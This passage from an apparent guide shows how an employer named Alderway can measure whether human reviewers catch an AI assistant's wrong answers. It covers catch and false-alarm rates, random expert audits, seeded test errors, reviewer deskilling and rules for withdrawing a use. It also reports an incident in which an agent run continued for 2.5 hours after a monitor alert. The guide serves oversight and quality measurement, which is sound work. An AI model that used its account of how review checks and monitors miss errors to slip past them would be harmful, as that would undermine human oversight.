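Alderway found 40 wrong answers about bank holiday pay because two managers received conflicting answers and reported the conflict. If the assistant had given both managers the old rate, the error might have gone unnoticed. Records of reports and corrections leave out the errors that everyone missed, so Alderway has to look for those deliberately.

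### Why common figures mislead

An override is a person's decision not to follow the assistant's answer. Suppose Alderway's staff and reviewers together override 2% of the week's 10,000 answers, or 200. Since 500 of the 10,000 are wrong, that rate could describe any of these weeks:

| What people overrode | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Errors still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong answers | 200 | 0 | 300 |
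| An equal mixture | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Only correct answers | 0 | 200 | 500 |

The approval rate is 98% in every row. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret, because overrides might fall to 1% after the assistant improves or after reviewers stop opening the sources. Few escalations could mean that few questions were hard, or that staff had given up on a slow queue. None of these figures measures whether people's decisions were right.

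### Six better measures

Some of the measures below use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real items to measure whether reviewers catch them.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong answers that reviewers correct, reject or escalate ÷ all wrong answers they review | Seeded errors, or an expert check of a random sample of reviewed answers |
| False alarm rate | Correct answers that reviewers reject or escalate as wrong ÷ all correct answers they review | An expert check of both approved and rejected answers |
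| Errors remaining after review | Wrong answers ÷ all answers in a random sample of accepted answers | An expert audit |
| Time to resolution | Time of the last correction − time of the first wrong answer | The assistant's logs and the case records |
| Repeat errors | Closed cases whose cause returns within 90 days ÷ all closed cases | A recorded cause for every case |
| Harm found later | Errors found after someone has acted on them ÷ all errors found, with the cost of each | Complaints, payment corrections and incident reports |

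At Alderway, staff reject 200 answers a week and reviewers question another 148 (60 errors and 88 false alarms). That leaves about 9,650 accepted answers, of which 240 are wrong, or 2.5%.

The catch rate can mislead without the false alarm rate. As Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out, a reviewer who rejected everything would seem to have perfect detection. They combine the two rates in a standard measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

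d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Suppose Priya catches 50% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, and Tom catches 60% with a 20% false-alarm rate. Priya's d′ is 1.28 and Tom's is 1.09. Tom catches more errors because he questions more answers, but he is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

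An average time to resolution doesn't show which stage caused the delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the time into three parts: from an AI agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agents' run continued for another 2.5 hours. Measuring only the time from alert to review would have missed those 2.5 hours.

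Counting from the managers' report would leave out up to 13 days when staff were using the wrong bank holiday rate. Alderway should also include open cases in its figures, because leaving out cases that are never resolved would make the average look better than it is.

To track harm found later, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether each defect was found during review, after review but before release, or after release. Alderway could record whether it found each error before approval, between approval and use, or after use. A rise in late discoveries may mean that reviewers are missing more errors or that staff are more willing to report them, so this measure needs an audit alongside it.

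### Random expert audits

In an audit, experts who haven't seen the reviewer's verdict check a random sample of accepted answers against the current source. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* reports that the team behind the UK government's public assistant manually scored 1,084 questions and answers from its first pilot. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. Alderway's experts should count a partial answer as wrong if the missing part would change what the employee does, the same test Alderway uses for other errors.

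Suppose the experts find 12 errors in a sample of 400 accepted answers. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%, so staff could be accepting anywhere from about 165 to 500 wrong answers a week. The interval comes from Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages. With p as the share of errors and n as the sample size, its limits are:

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

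To halve the width of the interval, Alderway needs roughly four times as many answers:

| Answers checked | Errors found | 95% interval | Experts' time, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 17 hours |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% | 67 hours |
| 1,600 | 48 | 2.3% to 4.0% | 267 hours |

Even a sample of 400 answers is too small to show whether Alderway's reviewers reduce the number of errors staff accept. Without review, staff would accept 300 errors among about 9,800 answers, or 3.1%, and with review the rate should be 2.5%. Both rates lie well inside the interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, Alderway would have to check about 13,000 answers with review and another 13,000 without it.

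Alderway can learn more by sampling only the answers that reviewers approved, because errors are more common among them. In a sample of 400, experts should find about 28 errors if reviewers catch half the errors in the answers they review, and about 53 if they catch none. If Alderway also samples unreviewed answers, it has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose the experts find errors in 7% of approved answers and 2% of unreviewed ones. The simple average is 4.5%, but Alderway has about 850 approved answers a week and 8,800 unreviewed ones, so the overall rate is about 2.4%.

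If experts find no errors in a sample of 300 answers, the overall error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. At that rate, they would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding no errors. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of answers checked gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors from a shared assistant often are not. If eight of the 12 errors come from one outdated page, the sample contains only five separate causes, and next month's result could be very different. The experts should record the source of each error and treat the interval as too narrow when several errors share a source.

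### Seeded errors

An audit measures the errors that reviewers missed, but finding enough errors of any one kind can take a long time. Airports have the same problem because real weapons are rare. Many of them use threat image projection, in which software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the method gives security screeners regular feedback and measures how many threats they detect. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

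Other fields have similar tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. They report that AI companies have published no comparable test of the people who review their AI agents' work.

#### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people also raise fewer false alarms, because they become less willing to report a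 target and look at fewer objects before they move on.

These are visual searches, a different task from checking an answer against a document. But only about 12% of the answers in Alderway's review queue are wrong, so a test in which half were wrong would probably overstate reviewers' catch rate in normal work.

Seeding errors may not by itself improve detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen every case. The main reason to seed errors is therefore to measure the catch rate.

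#### A test with 100 seeded errors

For ten weeks, Alderway can add ten seeded errors to the 1,000 answers it reviews each week. This raises the share of wrong answers in the queue only from 12% to about 13%, so errors remain nearly as rare as usual. If reviewers catch 50 of the 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate is about 40% to 60%. If seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones, that interval corresponds to catching about 48 to 72 of the 120 real errors each week.

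The result is too imprecise to rank individual reviewers. With six reviewers, each sees about 17 seeded errors, and someone who catches eight could have a true catch rate from 26% to 69%. Comparing d′ also requires correct answers that an expert has confirmed. A test with 100 wrong and 100 correct answers gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25 by Gan and Gan's calculation, which is more than the gap in d′ between Priya and Tom.

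The seeded errors should include omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested whether several AI systems could find 100 errors planted across ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Human reviewers may have similar trouble.

The team should also record which sources a reviewer opened. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one figure caught a third of seeded errors, and one that could look up nine caught them all. That result doesn't show how people would perform, but it illustrates how a low catch rate can come from too little checking rather than poor judgement. An Alderway reviewer who misses an error without opening the source may need more time, while one who misses it after opening the source may need training or a clearer screen.

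#### Realism and deception

Screeners can learn to recognise test images. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from one airport, and 34% of the images showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it, or a flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the threats the software inserted. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different settings, but the gap is a reason not to assume that screeners who do well on test images also detect real threats well.

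Alderway can make its seeded errors realistic by copying the assistant's real mistakes and usual style, as with the wrong replies in its staff test.

Staff should know that the programme exists, what it measures and who will see the results, but not which answers are seeded. Complete secrecy might produce a more accurate catch rate, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. But reviewers who discovered a secret test could reasonably feel that Alderway had set a trap for them, and might trust the escalation route less. Airports can require retraining because screeners see many test images, but Alderway has only 17 seeded errors and shouldn't penalise anyone on that basis.

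A seeded error must also never reach someone who might act on it:

1. The test team uses invented or closed questions, so no employee is waiting for the answer.
2. The software keeps a hidden list of seeded items and blocks their release, whatever the reviewer decides.
3. Once the reviewer has decided, the software reveals the mistake and shows the correct answer.
4. If the reviewer escalates the item, the software counts it as caught and closes it before it takes up a specialist's time.
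5. Each week, the team checks that it has closed every item it added. It treats a missing one as a real incident.

### Whether staff lose the skill to review

Reviewers who rarely work out an answer themselves may become worse at noticing when the assistant is wrong. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible bowel growths, experienced doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the AI.

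*Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for that fall, across 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skill hadn't changed.

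A newer Norwegian trial found no overall loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before that period and 30.0% after it. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

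The two results may not conflict. The Polish doctors still used AI for other patients while examining some without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, but their trial could have missed a modest effect because some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase and because doctors may improve with time. Alderway's reviewers will keep using the assistant, so they are more like the Polish doctors.

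#### Evidence from legal and software work

The closest evidence on office work comes from a 2026 trial in which David Autor of MIT and six Google researchers studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), describes a plan to give about two-thirds of participants an AI tool for daily work and compare them with lawyers who did the test tasks without AI. After three months, both groups reviewed a patent application without AI.

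Lawyers who had used the tool did 0.32 standard deviations better on this unaided review, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Most of the benefit went to senior lawyers, who gained 0.45. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that junior lawyers showed no average gain and that their results varied more. Only 91 lawyers completed the trial, and Google, which hires these firms to draft patents, paid for it. Still, the trial is good evidence that several months with an AI tool need not weaken experienced reviewers.

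*Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, in National Law Review, reports that in a trial with about 100 law students, those who had used AI to summarise legal sources then did better at applying them without AI. But students who had written strong memos on their own often made them worse when revising with AI. A reviewer who works out the right answer first could similarly abandon it after reading the assistant's.

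Results from software work are less encouraging, especially for people learning something new. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, developers who used AI while working with unfamiliar code later scored 17% lower on a skills test. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports that those who handed the whole task to AI learned least. It also describes a study in which 77% of people who had used AI without restrictions failed a later maintenance task that they had to do without AI, compared with 39% of those who had used it in a more structured way. These studies measured whether people learned a skill, not whether they lost one they already had. For Alderway, the main risk may therefore be that new reviewers never learn the policies well enough to do their checks.

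#### Keeping and testing the skill

A better assistant could make this problem harder to see. Gan and Gan modelled organisations that practise less as their automated checker improves. With the best checker, the simulated organisation detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked and 21.5% when it first failed. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why good results with the assistant's help are weak evidence of what reviewers can do without it.

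Some regulators already require practice. Gan and Gan cite US rules under which airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before they resume work. Alderway could have each reviewer answer a few questions a week without the assistant and test the whole group every quarter on new cases.

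To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, Alderway would need about 290 wrong answers in each test, or nearly 50 for each of its six reviewers. A smaller test could reliably detect only a larger fall.

### When to change or stop a use

An employer should set its limits before it sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to decide that whatever the assistant scored is good enough. The government began opening GOV.UK Chat to more users after two pilots, but its account of them names no score that the assistant had to reach. Alderway could write down rules like these:

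| Response | When Alderway should choose it |
|---|---|
| More review | Too many errors remain, and the extra reviews would cost less than the losses they prevent |
| Less review | Even the highest plausible error rate is too low to justify the cost |
| A changed assistant | Several errors share a cause, or an error returns after its case has closed |
| Withdrawal of the use | Serious errors get past review and no other safeguard would stop them |

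Alderway's 1,000 reviews cost about £9,760 a week, including false alarms and delay. If reviewers catch between 40% and 60% of errors, catching each one costs between £136 and £203. These reviews are worth keeping if an uncaught error costs £300 on average. But another 1,000 reviews, chosen at random from the remaining 9,000 answers, would include only about 20 errors. Reviewers would catch ten of them, at about £1,000 each. Having too many errors left is therefore not enough reason to review more answers. Alderway might do better to improve its ranking, its reviewers' catch rate or the pages behind the answers.

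Suppose an audit finds no errors in 300 answers about parking permits. The true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, if reviewers catch half of the errors, a £5 review breaks even only if an error costs £1,000 (5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5)). Alderway can stop reviewing these answers but should still include a few in each audit, because the parking rules or the assistant may change.

When reviewers can't reliably see a type of error, changing the assistant is the better response. If they catch only 10% of seeded omissions, adding reviewers who see the same screen will achieve little. The product owner could instead have the assistant show the policy's full list of required approvals.

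Some failures justify stopping a use of the assistant on little evidence. Suppose reviewers approve two of 20 seeded errors in changes to suppliers' bank details. The true miss rate could be from 3% to 30%, but Alderway doesn't need a more precise estimate to decide the risk is too high. It should stop using the assistant for these changes until it has an independent check, such as calling the supplier on a number already on file. Before Alderway resumes that use, the check should catch every error in a new, larger test.

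If serious cases start missing their deadlines because of a long queue, the product owner should switch off the affected topic that day, without waiting for the next audit.
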